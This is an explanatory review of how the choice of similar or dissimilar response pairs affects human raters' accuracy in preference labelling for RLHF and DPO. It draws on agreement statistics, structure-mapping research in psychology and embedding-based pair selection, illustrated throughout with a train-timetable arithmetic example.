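# How the choice and presentation of response pairs affects human raters' accuracy

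## How pairs of model outputs are labelled, and what counts as accuracy

In preference labelling, a person called a rater reads a prompt and two language model responses to it, then records which response is better. Developers use these records to train models and to compare them. Someone must first choose which two responses to show together. The responses may be near-copies that differ in one word, or they may share little beyond the topic, and this choice may affect how often raters are right and which errors they notice.

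Suppose a question asks how long a train was moving if it left at 14:10, arrived at 16:45 and stopped for 20 minutes on the way. The journey took 2 h 35 min, so the train was moving for 2 h 15 min. A model that misreads the arrival time as 16:54 makes a local error, which is confined to one element of the response. A rater can catch it by checking one number against the question. A model that gets the journey time and the stop right but adds them, answering 2 h 55 min, makes a relational error. The addition is correct, but the response connects the stop to the journey in the wrong way. To catch this error, the rater has to recognise that the stop should be subtracted from the journey time.

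### What a rater sees and records

The simplest interface shows the prompt above two side-by-side responses, and the rater picks one. Most tasks require more than this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, gave participants five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 response pairs, each judged by three to five raters. They either used a six-point preference scale with no option for a tie or marked that neither response was valid, and they justified each choice in a sentence or two.

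Tasks also differ in how much help they give raters. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters saw the reference answer next to the two responses. Their instructions were to prioritize correctness and consider length, fluency and formatting only when the responses were otherwise equal. A rater who sees the reference answer "2 h 15 min" can label the train pair correctly by comparing it with each response's final answer, without looking at the faulty step.

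Raters also skip parts of the responses. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that 300 crowd workers had to uncover it with the mouse. The words they skipped clustered near the ends of responses, and they skipped more of the response they went on to reject. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists a similar bias in preference data, in which the opening of a response can influence the label disproportionately. Uncovering text with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading, so the amount of skipping may differ in normal labelling. But conclusions tend to come last, as does the misplaced plus sign in the train example, so raters may miss errors there.

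### From labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training on such labels. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model for responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives any response y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y). Training fits these numbers to the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b:

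P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, a rater is predicted to prefer each with 50% probability. The predicted probability that the rater prefers the response with the higher reward is 73% when the rewards differ by 1 and 95% when they differ by 3. When a rater has preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which decreases as the reward for y⁺ rises relative to the reward for y⁻.

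Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. *Preference Packing* (2026) explains that DPO keeps the same form of loss but calculates the reward from the language model itself. This reward is β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β sets the scale. With either method, a wrong label pushes the model towards the worse response.

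Only the difference in reward enters the formula, and a larger difference makes the preference more reliable, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out. That difference represents the quality gap, which is the true difference in quality between the two responses. The formula has no term for similarity, so under its assumptions a rater should do equally well whether the faulty train answer is paired with a near-copy with a minus sign or with a correct answer in a wholly different layout. Whether this is true of real raters is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about how to choose pairs depends on the answer.

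### Where the pairs come from

To make a pair, developers can sample one model twice, ask two different models, or edit a copy of one response. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and always paired responses from different ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used one model for both responses, once with the user's stored memories and once without. The researchers then had a language model rank 100 candidate pairs for each participant and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences based on those memories, so participants never saw most of the pairs in which memory had changed little. Editing gives the most control. If a designer changes a minus to a plus in a correct solution to a train problem and adjusts the total, they know the right label before any rater sees the pair.

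How alike two responses are depends largely on whether they come from the same model. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 responses from each of 18 models to each of 279 prompts. Two responses from the same model differed in length by 486 characters on average, and two from different models by 1,511. One response used headers and the other did not in 8% of same-model pairs and 40% of two-model pairs. General content varied much less. On a distance measure where randomly matched responses scored 0.895, same-model pairs scored 0.101 and two-model pairs 0.176. A developer who switches from one model to two will therefore mostly get pairs that differ more in form.

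That contrast grew between the 2024 and 2026 releases of five model families. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Most of the models were small, and large commercial systems may behave differently.

### Agreement, accuracy and error detection

Agreement is how often raters give the same label. Accuracy is how often the label matches an independently established answer. Error detection is whether a rater finds a particular error. Three raters who all prefer the tidy response that adds the 20 minutes have perfect agreement but zero accuracy. If they all prefer the response with 2 h 15 min because it is shorter, their accuracy is perfect even though none of them detected the error in the other response.

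*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measures the gap between accuracy and error detection. One person checked image labels, about half of which the researchers knew to be wrong. The checker was right on 86% of the decided cases and never called a correct label wrong, but missed 29% of the wrong labels. These figures are rough because they come from one checker and 14 wrong labels, but in general, accuracy can hide many misses because it also counts the correct items that a checker accepts.

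A pair in Qiu and colleagues comes closer to the train example. Both responses explain a linear graph, which is a row of points with each joined to the next. One defines it correctly, while the other defines it as having exactly two connections at every point, then gives an example whose end points have only one. Someone who knows the subject can reject that definition by itself, and anyone else could still catch the error by comparing the definition with the example. In the original data, 25 raters gave the self-contradictory response a mean quality score of 3.92 out of 5 and the correct one 3.20. The raters were scoring general quality and may have preferred the incorrect response because it is far shorter, so their scores don't show whether anyone noticed the contradiction.

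Most figures for preference data concern agreement, because agreement needs no answer key. Raw percentages flatter raters, since two people who toss coins between two options agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement that the researchers observe and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce from the same stock of labels. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On an ordered scale alpha can also treat a near miss as milder than a reversal. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa follow the same idea with slightly different sums.

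Correcting for chance agreement lowers the score sharply when nearly all labels are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), one rater accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, but kappa was 0 because a rater who accepts everything would match the other just as often by chance. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a milder case from the coding of political texts, with raw agreement of 0.987 and an alpha of 0.869. An alpha from one study therefore can't be compared directly with a percentage from another.

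Three more sources belong with the preference studies above. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had experts compare long research reports. *TaP* (2025) checked human labels on a sample of general response pairs, and *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had raters compare research ideas.

| Source | Task | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
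| de Langis and colleagues | 1,000 chatbot pairs, three raters each, no ties | alpha 0.25 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 5,651 pairs, three experts each | Fleiss' kappa 0.428; same choice in 71.4% |
| *TaP* | 300 pairs, ties allowed | close to 80% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | research ideas, ties allowed | 44.0% exact; 90.0% if only opposite choices count as disagreement |
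| Wang and colleagues | 40,476 pairs, six strengths | weighted kappa 0.890, after filtering |

Much of the spread in these agreement figures comes from how agreement is calculated. When two labels are used about equally often, an alpha of 0.25 means that two raters make the same choice a little over 62% of the time. The 44.0% and 90.0% figures describe the same labels and differ only in how ties are treated. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most, and they dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Their 0.890 therefore describes data from which much of the disagreement had been removed. Agreement also varied by subject among the experts who compared research reports, with a kappa of 0.503 on law and regulation and 0.348 on the arts.

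Agreement between raters sets loose limits on accuracy. When two raters pick opposite responses and one response really is better, exactly one of them is right. If they agree on 71.4% of pairs, their average accuracy must therefore be between 14.3% and 85.7%. Only an answer key can narrow that range. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that judge answers about images, gets one by asking experts whether each response is correct before asking which they prefer. This separates pairs with one correct and one incorrect response from pairs in which the experts just liked one better.

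### Whether a label records a preference at all

Researchers can also compare a label with the rater's own later judgement, a standard that *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) includes alongside the common truth. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called that response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Some of the disagreement between raters may therefore arise because each rater's judgements change over time.

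*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons for doubt. Survey researchers have known for sixty years that people will give an opinion they do not hold if someone asks, and they call the result a non-attitude. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever is salient, and might form different ones the next day. Finally, some raters have stable views but judge different things, because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeat tests cannot detect this last problem, since each rater stays consistent.

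In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100, the researchers found 44 cases where one person had given identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% of these cases as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences made up on the spot. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 16.7% of the ratings of equivalent but differently worded prompts were more than 30 points apart.

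The percentages for PRISM are shares of cases that the researchers had already picked for inconsistency and then sorted into types using their own judgement. The data are also scores for single items, so the problem's frequency in side-by-side labels is unknown, although the 68.0% repeat figure suggests that it still occurs there. Ghafouri and colleagues do not want to abandon human feedback, and they leave open whether the problem affects factual tasks less than value-laden ones.

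The train question should suffer less, because its answer doesn't depend on how the rater feels. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, likewise assumes that model outputs have a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it at once. Without that assumption, researchers could measure whether raters agree but not whether they are accurate. The agenda is concerned with systematic human error, which comes from limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning. Random errors tend to cancel out across many raters, but systematic errors do not and may even raise agreement. For example, if raters reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns they may, adding more raters will produce a firmer majority for the wrong answer.

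### What "similar" can mean

Surface similarity is how alike two responses are in wording, length and format. Structural similarity is how far their parts correspond and relate to each other in the same way, for instance when both responses contain the same steps in the same order. Both kinds of similarity are separate from the quality gap between the responses.

Raters differ in what they count as similar. Qiu and colleagues had eight people score 90 response pairs from 1 to 5, first for overall similarity and a day later for meaning and form separately. Three people scored each pair. Alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.606 for form, 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for meaning. Alpha may have been higher for form partly because the researchers had edited some responses to vary headers, bullet points and stock phrases while keeping the content, and wider variation tends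 to raise alpha. The gap between form and meaning is smaller if scores within one point of each other count as agreement. By that measure, raters agreed in 84.1% of comparisons for form and 81.5% for meaning.

When people scored a pair again with the order reversed, they repeated their exact score for meaning in 19 of 24 cases and for form in 18 of 24, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the low figure on meaning. They seem to have had fairly steady ideas of when two responses mean the same thing, but those ideas differed from person to person. An instruction to "use similar pairs" therefore needs to specify the kind of similarity.

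Embedding similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, correlated at 0.417 with the human scores for meaning and had no significant correlation with those for form. De Langis and colleagues used a measure of this kind to test whether raters re-read more when the two responses are similar. They found no relation, but their test doesn't show whether similarity in layout or steps would affect re-reading. The "structural" measures in Qiu and colleagues count length, paragraphs, headers and lists, which are all surface features. None of their 25 measures tests whether two solutions take the same steps in the same order.

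The train question shows how the kinds come apart. Let the wrong answer read: "From 14:10 to 16:45 is 2 h 35 min. The stop took 20 min. 2 h 35 min + 20 min = 2 h 55 min." A rater might see it next to any of these:

| Other response in the pair | Surface similarity | Structural similarity | Gap in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "From 14:10 to 16:45 is 2 h 35 min. The stop took 20 min. 2 h 35 min − 20 min = 2 h 15 min." | very high | very high | wrong against right |
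| "It is 50 minutes to 15:00, an hour to 16:00 and 45 minutes to 16:45. The train stood for 20 of those 155 minutes, so it moved for 135, or 2 h 15 min." | low | partial | wrong against right |
| "The trip lasted 155 minutes. With the 20-minute stop that makes 175 minutes, or 2 h 55 min." | low | high | none: both wrong |

With the near-copy, the error appears as a plus sign where the other response has a minus, which psychologists call an alignable difference. The answer that counts from hour to hour is just as correct as the near-copy, so if raters did better with one than the other, the likely reason would be similarity rather than the gap in quality. When both responses add the 20 minutes, no choice between them is accurate. A rater who notices can record the problem only if the task offers a tie or a "neither is valid" option. Wang and colleagues removed every pair for which any rater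 chose "neither is valid".

### Four views on what to show raters

One view is that raters should compare similar responses, because the difference that matters is easier to find when little else differs. A second is that they should compare dissimilar responses, because similar ones are often close in quality, which makes their labels noisy. A third is that raters should judge responses one at a time, because a comparison draws attention to differences and raters can miss an error that both responses share. The fourth is that raters should see both responses together, however similar they are, and get help matching the parts of one to the parts of the other.

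## The case for similar pairs

People who favour similar pairs expect raters to notice the misplaced plus sign in the faulty train answer more often when it appears beside its near-copy than beside the answer that counts from hour to hour. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1990s, using words and pictures instead of model outputs, and found that people name a difference more easily when the two things are alike. The opposite result would also have been plausible, since two things that differ widely have more differences to find.

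### How people line two things up

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure-mapping theory in 1983 to explain analogies, such as the comparison of an atom to the solar system. Gentner and Markman (1997) argue that people use the same process when they compare two things that are simply alike.

Gentner assumes that people hold a thing in mind as a structure rather than a list of features. The structure contains objects, attributes of objects, relations between objects, and relations between relations. In the train solution, the journey and the stop are objects, and their lengths are attributes. Subtracting the stop from the journey is a relation between them. The step from that subtraction to the final answer is a relation that contains another relation.

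To compare two structures, people look for the best way to match their parts. A computer model called the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) spells out how this could work. Lovett, Sagi and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling Perceptual Similarity as Analogy Resolves the Paradox of Difference Detection*, describe three steps:

1. SME finds all the local matches, which are mainly attributes or relations that occur in both structures. It does not yet check whether these matches fit together.
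2. It gathers the local matches into clusters that obey two rules. If two relations match, the things they connect must match too, and no element may match more than one element on the other side.
3. It merges compatible clusters into an overall mapping, favouring the one that preserves the largest and deepest system of connected relations.

Gentner calls this preference for connected relations systematicity. It may lead people to match parts that play the same role even when the parts look different. Gentner and Markman (1994), in *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, illustrate this with two drawings. The first has a circle above a square, along with a triangle, and the second has a square above a circle. A viewer could match the two circles, or could match the two upper shapes because each is above something. If the viewer matches the upper shapes, the difference between circle and square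 is alignable because both shapes fill the same role. The triangle is a nonalignable difference because it corresponds to nothing in the second drawing.

On this account, people notice alignable differences where they have matched two structures. Two things with more structure in common have more of these matches. Gentner and Markman therefore predicted that people would find differences more easily in similar pairs, even though dissimilar pairs contain more differences.

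### How many differences people find

In 1993 Markman and Gentner asked people to list what pairs of words had in common and how they differed. People listed more commonalities and more alignable differences for similar pairs, and more nonalignable differences for dissimilar pairs. The total number of differences was about the same for both kinds of pair. The 1994 experiments added time pressure to see which differences came to mind most easily.

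In the first experiment, 32 students saw 40 word pairs and had five minutes to write one difference for as many pairs as they could, starting with the easiest. Half the pairs were similar, such as hotel and motel, and half were dissimilar, such as rocket and motel. Other students had rated the similar pairs 7.00 and the dissimilar pairs 1.67 on a nine-point similarity scale. The researchers also made a second version of the test that paired the same 80 words differently, so that the result could not be due to some words being easier than others.

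A difference counted as alignable if it contrasted the two things on one property, such as one being expensive and the other cheap. It counted as nonalignable if it only said that something true of one thing was not true of the other, such as that people read magazines but do not read kittens.

The students might have written more about similar pairs only because those pairs caught their attention. In the second experiment, 24 students therefore saw only similar pairs and another 24 saw only dissimilar ones.

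| Mean number of differences per student | Similar pairs | Dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds on one sheet: all differences | 11.44 | 5.88 |
| Alignable | 8.97 | 3.88 |
| Nonalignable | 2.47 | 2.00 |
| One kind per student: all differences | 18.42 | 13.79 |
| Alignable | 15.63 | 11.54 |
| Nonalignable | 2.79 | 2.25 |

Students found almost twice as many differences for similar pairs as for dissimilar ones when they could choose which kind to work on, and about a third more when they could not. The smaller figure applies better to rating, because raters have to judge whichever pair they are given. In both experiments, alignable differences accounted for about nine tenths of the gap between similar and dissimilar pairs.

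People also gave more specific differences for similar pairs. In the first experiment, 65% of the answers for dissimilar pairs concerned the items' function or category, while answers for similar pairs covered parts, size, location, power source, age and temperature. If raters behave the same way, they will tend to make broad remarks about dissimilar responses ("this one is more detailed") and remarks about particular steps in similar ones.

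People may have learned how pairs like hotel and motel differ long before the experiment. To address this possibility, Gentner and Gunn (2001), in *Structural alignment facilitates the noticing of differences*, had people compare some of the pairs first. In an early report of this work, *Structural Alignment Facilitates Discovering Differences* (Gentner and Gunn, 1998), half of the 48 participants named something that the two items in each pair had in common, and the other half described a connection between the items. For tree and child, the commonality might be that both grow, and the connection might be that a child climbs a tree. Everyone then did the timed difference task with these pairs and some new ones.

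People who had named commonalities listed differences for 8.5 of the old pairs and 7.1 of the new ones, while those who had described connections did so for 6.1 and 7.2. So thinking about the two items together had not helped them and may have made differences harder to list. The answers for a locket and a safe deposit box suggest why. People who had noted that both keep valuable things safe tended to write that one holds things of emotional value and the other things of financial value. People who had imagined putting the locket in the box gave varied answers about size, price and whether you can wear the item.

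The benefit of prior comparison was modest, and in another experiment from the same report the gap was only 5.9 against 5.4. But the benefit supports the idea that people find differences by matching parts, which they may not do even when they see both items. A rater could likewise read two responses in full without working out which steps correspond. Some annotation tools try to help with this matching.

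### Seeing that two things differ and seeing how

*What Difference Reveals About Similarity* (Sagi, Gentner and Lovett, 2012) found, in four experiments with images, that people were faster to state a particular difference between two images when the images were similar, but faster to say that the images differed when they were dissimilar. Older experiments had also found that people are quicker to report that two things are different when the things are dissimilar.

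The steps of structure-mapping can explain the reversal. If two images have very few local matches, a person can answer "different" at once, without working out which part corresponds to which. To name a specific difference, the person generally has to complete the mapping, which takes less time when the images share more structure.

Lovett and colleagues then asked which kind of similarity matters for each task. They made images from five silhouettes in a frame and separately varied whether a pair of images shared most of their objects and whether the objects were arranged similarly. Twenty students pressed a key to say whether two images were the same or different. Another 33 typed a difference between the two images, and the researchers recorded when they began to type.

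| Arrangement | Objects in common | Seconds to say "different" | Seconds to begin naming a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Many | 1.67 | 3.93 |
| Similar | Few | 1.24 | 4.06 |
| Different | Many | 1.15 | 4.27 |
| Different | Few | 1.11 | 4.19 |

Similar arrangements and shared objects both slowed people down when they only had to say "different". When they had to name a difference, a similar arrangement made them about a quarter of a second faster, and shared objects had no reliable effect. Likewise, people named a difference sooner when the computer model, SME, found a stronger overall mapping between the images (a correlation of −0.47), but the number of matching objects did not significantly predict how long they took.

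The arrangement also affected which difference people named. When one pair had a similar arrangement, 12 of 17 people gave an alignable difference, contrasting a star in one image with a plus sign in the other. When the arrangement changed, only 4 of 14 did, and nobody contrasted the star with the plus sign. These counts come from a preliminary analysis of two pairs of images, but they bear more directly on error detection than the response times do, because drawing a rater's attention to a difference may help them find an error, and saving them a quarter of a second does not.

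If the result carries over to text, structural similarity should help raters more than surface similarity. For example, a correct answer to the train question could be worded differently from the faulty one: "The trip lasted 155 minutes. Without the 20-minute stop, that leaves 135 minutes, or 2 h 15 min." Because it follows the same steps as the faulty answer, it should help raters notice the faulty addition almost as well as a near-copy would. This is uncertain, because a viewer can see the arrangement of five silhouettes at a glance, but a rater has to read sentences to find their steps, and different wording may make that harder.

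In the same experiment, students doing the same-or-different task missed the difference in about 17% of the trials with two different images. Lovett and colleagues left these misses out of the response times. A rater who skims two nearly identical responses could make the same mistake, and in the train example the only differences come at the end, where de Langis and colleagues found that raters skip the most words. The advantage for similar pairs therefore depends on the rater looking for a difference and reading far enough to reach it.

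### What the theory predicts for the train answers

In the near-copy pair, the departure and arrival times, journey times and stops all match. The responses differ only in the sign between the journey and the stop, which is plus in one and minus in the other, and in the total that results. Because the two signs have the same place in the calculation, a rater who lines up the responses will pair them. Once raters see that the totals disagree, they have one place to look for the cause.

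Raters have much more to sort out with the answer that counts from hour to hour. Its 50 minutes to 15:00, hour to 16:00 and 45 minutes to 16:45 have no counterparts in the faulty answer. Its total of 155 minutes matches the faulty answer's 2 h 35 min, but raters have to convert the units to see that. The faulty addition corresponds to the clause about the train standing for 20 of those minutes, which contains no minus sign. Raters can still match the two solutions at the level of "journey, then stop, then answer", but that takes more work, and they may only remark that the responses use different methods.

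A rater who solves the problem independently can label either pair correctly without finding the faulty step. So the theory gives more reason to expect similar pairs to improve error detection than to expect them to improve label accuracy.

Most similar pairs do not isolate a mistake the way an edited near-copy does. Two responses from the same model may follow the same steps, which should make their structure easier to compare, but they may also differ in dozens of small wording choices. Each of these is an alignable difference too, so a rater who has matched the parts must still work out which difference is an error.

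The theory gives less support to similar pairs when the error is an omission. Suppose a response leaves out the stop and answers 2 h 35 min. The subtraction in the correct response then has no counterpart. This makes it a nonalignable difference, and people tend to give such differences less weight. Gentner and Markman cite a 1974 experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy in which people compared pairs of students on test scores. Both students had taken one of the tests, and each had also taken a test that the other had not. People consistently gave more weight to the shared test. A missing step may still be obvious in a short answer, and Lovett and colleagues accept that people can name a very salient difference, such as an elephant in only one of two pictures, without aligning the pictures. In a long response, however, a missing safety warning could be easier to overlook than a wrong one.

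### Knowing which is better and knowing why

A study of children and model buildings is a closer parallel to relational errors. *Rapid Learning in a Children's Museum via Analogical Comparison* (Gentner, Levine and colleagues, 2015) tested whether children aged six to eight in a Chicago museum could discover that a diagonal brace keeps a building steady. Each child in the two training groups compared a building with a diagonal brace to one with a horizontal crosspiece. The two buildings looked very alike for one group and quite different for the other. The children wiggled both buildings, and nearly all of them found out which was stronger.

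The researchers then gave each child a beam and asked where to put it to steady a wobbly frame. Children who had compared similar buildings placed it diagonally more often than chance, while those who had compared dissimilar buildings or none at all did no better than chance.

Zheng, Goldwater and Gentner (2025), in *Structural Alignment and Linguistic Contrast Help Children Learn a Key Principle*, repeated the comparison with 64 children aged five to seven. After wiggling the buildings, every child knew which was stronger. In the repair task, 78% of the children who had seen the similar pair placed the beam diagonally, compared with 41% of those who had seen the dissimilar pair. When the children later had to pick the stronger of two new buildings by sight, 84% of the similar-pair group and 53% of the dissimilar-pair group chose correctly. Before that second task, half the children in each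 group had also heard the experimenter say that the strong building "has a brace". This helped too, as 88% of the children who heard it chose correctly, compared with 50% of those who did not. The similar pair also had the advantage in a second experiment with 116 children, which included tests two to five days later.

Choosing the stronger building is like giving a preference label, and noticing the brace is like detecting the error behind the label. Both groups had perfect accuracy on the wiggled buildings, so a researcher who recorded only their choices would have concluded that similarity made no difference. A study of raters that records only preference labels could similarly miss the benefit of similar pairs.

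The parallel is limited because wiggling the buildings showed the children which was better, and raters usually have no such test. The dissimilar buildings also differed in both layout and appearance, so the result can't show whether surface or structural similarity was responsible. Zheng and colleagues add that people new to a subject rarely compare dissimilar cases unless prompted. Raters who know a subject well may compare differently structured solutions without help. If so, similar pairs would matter most for raters with the least expertise.

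### When different surfaces help

Research on learning seems to favour cases that look different. In studies that Gick and Holyoak published in 1983, people had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also damage healthy tissue. The solution is to send weak rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumour. People who had first compared two stories with an analogous solution were far more likely to find it than people who had read only one. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner reported in 1999 that business students who compared two negotiation cases were better at applying the strategy to a new situation than students who had studied the cases separately. They reported a similar benefit in 2003. *Spatial Alignment Facilitates Visual Comparison in Children* (2022) describes a study by Kurtz, Miao and Gentner in which students read about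 two different cases of heat flow. Students were more likely to see the shared causal pattern if they compared the cases than if they described each one separately.

Structure-mapping can explain these results too. Matching two cases that share little except a relation makes that relation stand out. If the cases are nearly identical, a learner can't tell the relation that matters from the details that happen to go with it. Zheng and colleagues make this point about children, who would form only narrow concepts if they never compared things that look different.

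But these studies tested people who compared two cases against people who had seen only one case or had considered the two separately, so they do not show that dissimilar cases work better than similar ones. Comparing similar cases can also teach a relation. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which Loewenstein and Gentner showed three-year-olds a model room and asked them to find a toy in the matching place in another room. The room held two identical pieces of furniture, so the children could tell some places apart only by their position. Children who had first compared the model with a nearly identical one were right about these places more than 70% of the time, versus 42% for children who had seen just one model.

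The building studies did compare similar pairs with dissimilar ones, and the similar pairs worked better. But the lesson in those studies was a difference between the two buildings, whereas the lesson in the tumour stories and the heat-flow cases was something both cases had in common. The prediction therefore depends on the rater's task. To find a misplaced plus sign, a rater needs two responses with the same structure and as few other differences as possible. To learn that stops don't count as moving time, the same rater might do better to compare the train solution with a correct solution about the playing time of a football match with a half-time break. The wording and setting would differ, but both solutions would subtract the pause.

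That second comparison belongs in a rater's training, since the two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt and one of them may be wrong. It also doesn't support using pairs that differ in structure, because the learner still has to match the steps of one case to those of the other.

### Noticing a difference without knowing which side is wrong

The main objection to similar pairs is that a rater can notice a difference and still not know which response has the error. For example, a rater who sees a plus in one response and a minus in the other still has to decide whether to add the stop or subtract it.

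A simple formula separates the two problems. Let d be the probability that the rater notices the decisive difference, and k the probability that, having noticed it, they judge it correctly. If raters who miss the difference guess between the two responses, then

P(correct label) = d × k + (1 − d) / 2.

Suppose, for illustration, that a similar pair raises d, the chance that a rater notices the decisive difference, from 0.5 to 0.9. Accuracy rises from 70% to 86% if raters usually judge that difference correctly once they see it (k = 0.9), and stays at 50% if k is 0.5. If raters share a misconception and k is 0.3, accuracy falls from 40% to 32% because they apply the misconception more often. These figures are based on raters guessing at random when they miss the difference. Real raters may go by length or tone instead, so their accuracy would also depend on how well those cues track quality.

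However, knowing where to look can itself raise k. A rater who has found the two signs no longer has to check the whole solution. They only have to decide whether the time between departure and arrival already includes the stop, which most adults can do. The same applies to questions that need outside knowledge. If two otherwise identical responses recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug, a rater who doesn't know the right dose can look it up. If the responses also differ in their explanations, order and warnings, the rater may not realise they need to check the dose.

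Some research on decisions supports the reply. Gentner and Markman describe a 1986 study in which Tversky and Kahneman varied how easily people could line up the features of their options. People strayed from the best choice more often when the features were hard to line up. This study looked at the quality of people's choices, whereas in the word and picture experiments any true difference counted as a success and people never had to decide which side was wrong. The result suggests that easier alignment can improve decisions when people know enough to judge what they find, but it offers little to a rater who can neither work out the right dose nor look it up.

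## The case for dissimilar pairs

A rater can find the difference between two similar responses and still have no good reason to prefer either one. Suppose one answer to the train question ends "so the train moved for 2 h 15 min" and another, otherwise identical, ends "so it was moving for 2 h 15 min". The change in wording doesn't make either answer better. People who favour dissimilar pairs think that many similar pairs are like this. Two responses that share most of their text will usually share most of their strengths and errors, so they differ little in quality. A rater asked to compare them may guess, call a tie or choose differently if shown the same pair again.

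### What a close pair costs

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater has a 55% chance of choosing the better response when the rewards differ by 0.2, and an 88% chance when they differ by 2. If three raters judge independently and the majority decides, accuracy rises from 88% to 96% for the wide gap, but only from 55% to 57% for the narrow one. A developer would need about 137 raters on the narrow-gap pair to match a single rater's accuracy on the wide-gap pair, and could spend the same money labeling 137 wide-gap pairs once each.

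Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, base a method for choosing pairs on this argument. Citing earlier studies, they say that 30–40% of pairs in existing human-labelled data are incorrect or ambiguous. They suggest generating several responses to each prompt, which language models can do cheaply, and paying people to label only two. They accept that similar pairs might teach a model finer distinctions, but expect people to mislabel them more often.

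### Choosing pairs by embedding similarity

To measure how alike two responses are, Zhang and colleagues run each one through a language model and average the lists of numbers that its last layer produces for each token (a word or part of a word). This average is the response's embedding. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

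The closer the cosine is to 1, the more alike the model's representations of the two responses are. The researchers embed the responses without the prompt. Embeddings of the prompt and response together changed a good deal during DPO training, but embeddings of the responses alone changed only slightly, and the similarities between them held steady. A developer can therefore choose all the pairs before training starts.

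They compared four ways to choose a pair from the responses to one prompt:

- The hard pair has the highest cosine similarity.
- The easy pair has the lowest.
- For the centroid pair, an algorithm called K-means sorts the responses into two clusters, and the researchers take the response nearest the centre of each.
- The random pair serves as a baseline.

Suppose a model has written three answers to the train question: the faulty one, its near-copy with a minus sign, and the correct one that counts hour by hour. The faulty answer and its near-copy would almost certainly form the hard pair, although only the near-copy is correct. The easy pair would include the hour-by-hour answer and either of the other two. If it includes the near-copy, both answers are correct, and the rater can only choose between them on style.

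With three responses, K-means puts two in one cluster, usually the two most similar, and the third in its own. The centroid pair then consists of the third response and one of the other two. This is sometimes the easy pair and sometimes the pair of middling similarity, but hardly ever the hard pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. SHP2 contains Reddit posts and replies, with scores that reflect users' votes. Most posts had three replies, so the researchers could compare different pairs for the same prompt. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, has one pair of model responses per prompt, with separate sets for helpfulness and harmlessness. Here the researchers ranked all the pairs by similarity and called the more similar half hard and the less similar half easy.

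They used DPO to train three small models on each selection: Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters), Pythia (2.8 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion). On separate test pairs, they then calculated the margin, which is the average amount by which the reward for the preferred response exceeds the reward for the rejected one.

| Pairs used for training on SHP2 | Margin for Phi-1.5 | Margin for Pythia | Margin for Llama 2 |
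|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.78 | 1.88 | 2.85 |
| Random | 1.18 | 2.23 | 3.18 |
| Easy | 1.22 | 2.33 | 3.28 |
| Centroid | 1.41 | 2.54 | 3.65 |

All three models had their smallest margin after training on hard pairs. Compared with random pairs, easy pairs raised the margin by only 0.04 to 0.10, while hard pairs lowered it by 0.33 to 0.40. The centroid pairs did best, even though the responses in some of them were more similar than those in the easy pairs. So the SHP2 results give a developer more reason to avoid the most similar pair than to look for the most different one.

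On HH-RLHF, training on the easy half again gave larger margins than training on the hard half or a random half. Models trained on easy pairs also reached the random half's margin with 28% to 65% fewer labels, hence the claim that the method can save up to 65% of raters' work. That figure is based on the number of pairs, not the time each one takes to judge. The two halves also contain different prompts, so the easy half may have had easier questions as well as more varied responses.

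### Whether the labels were better

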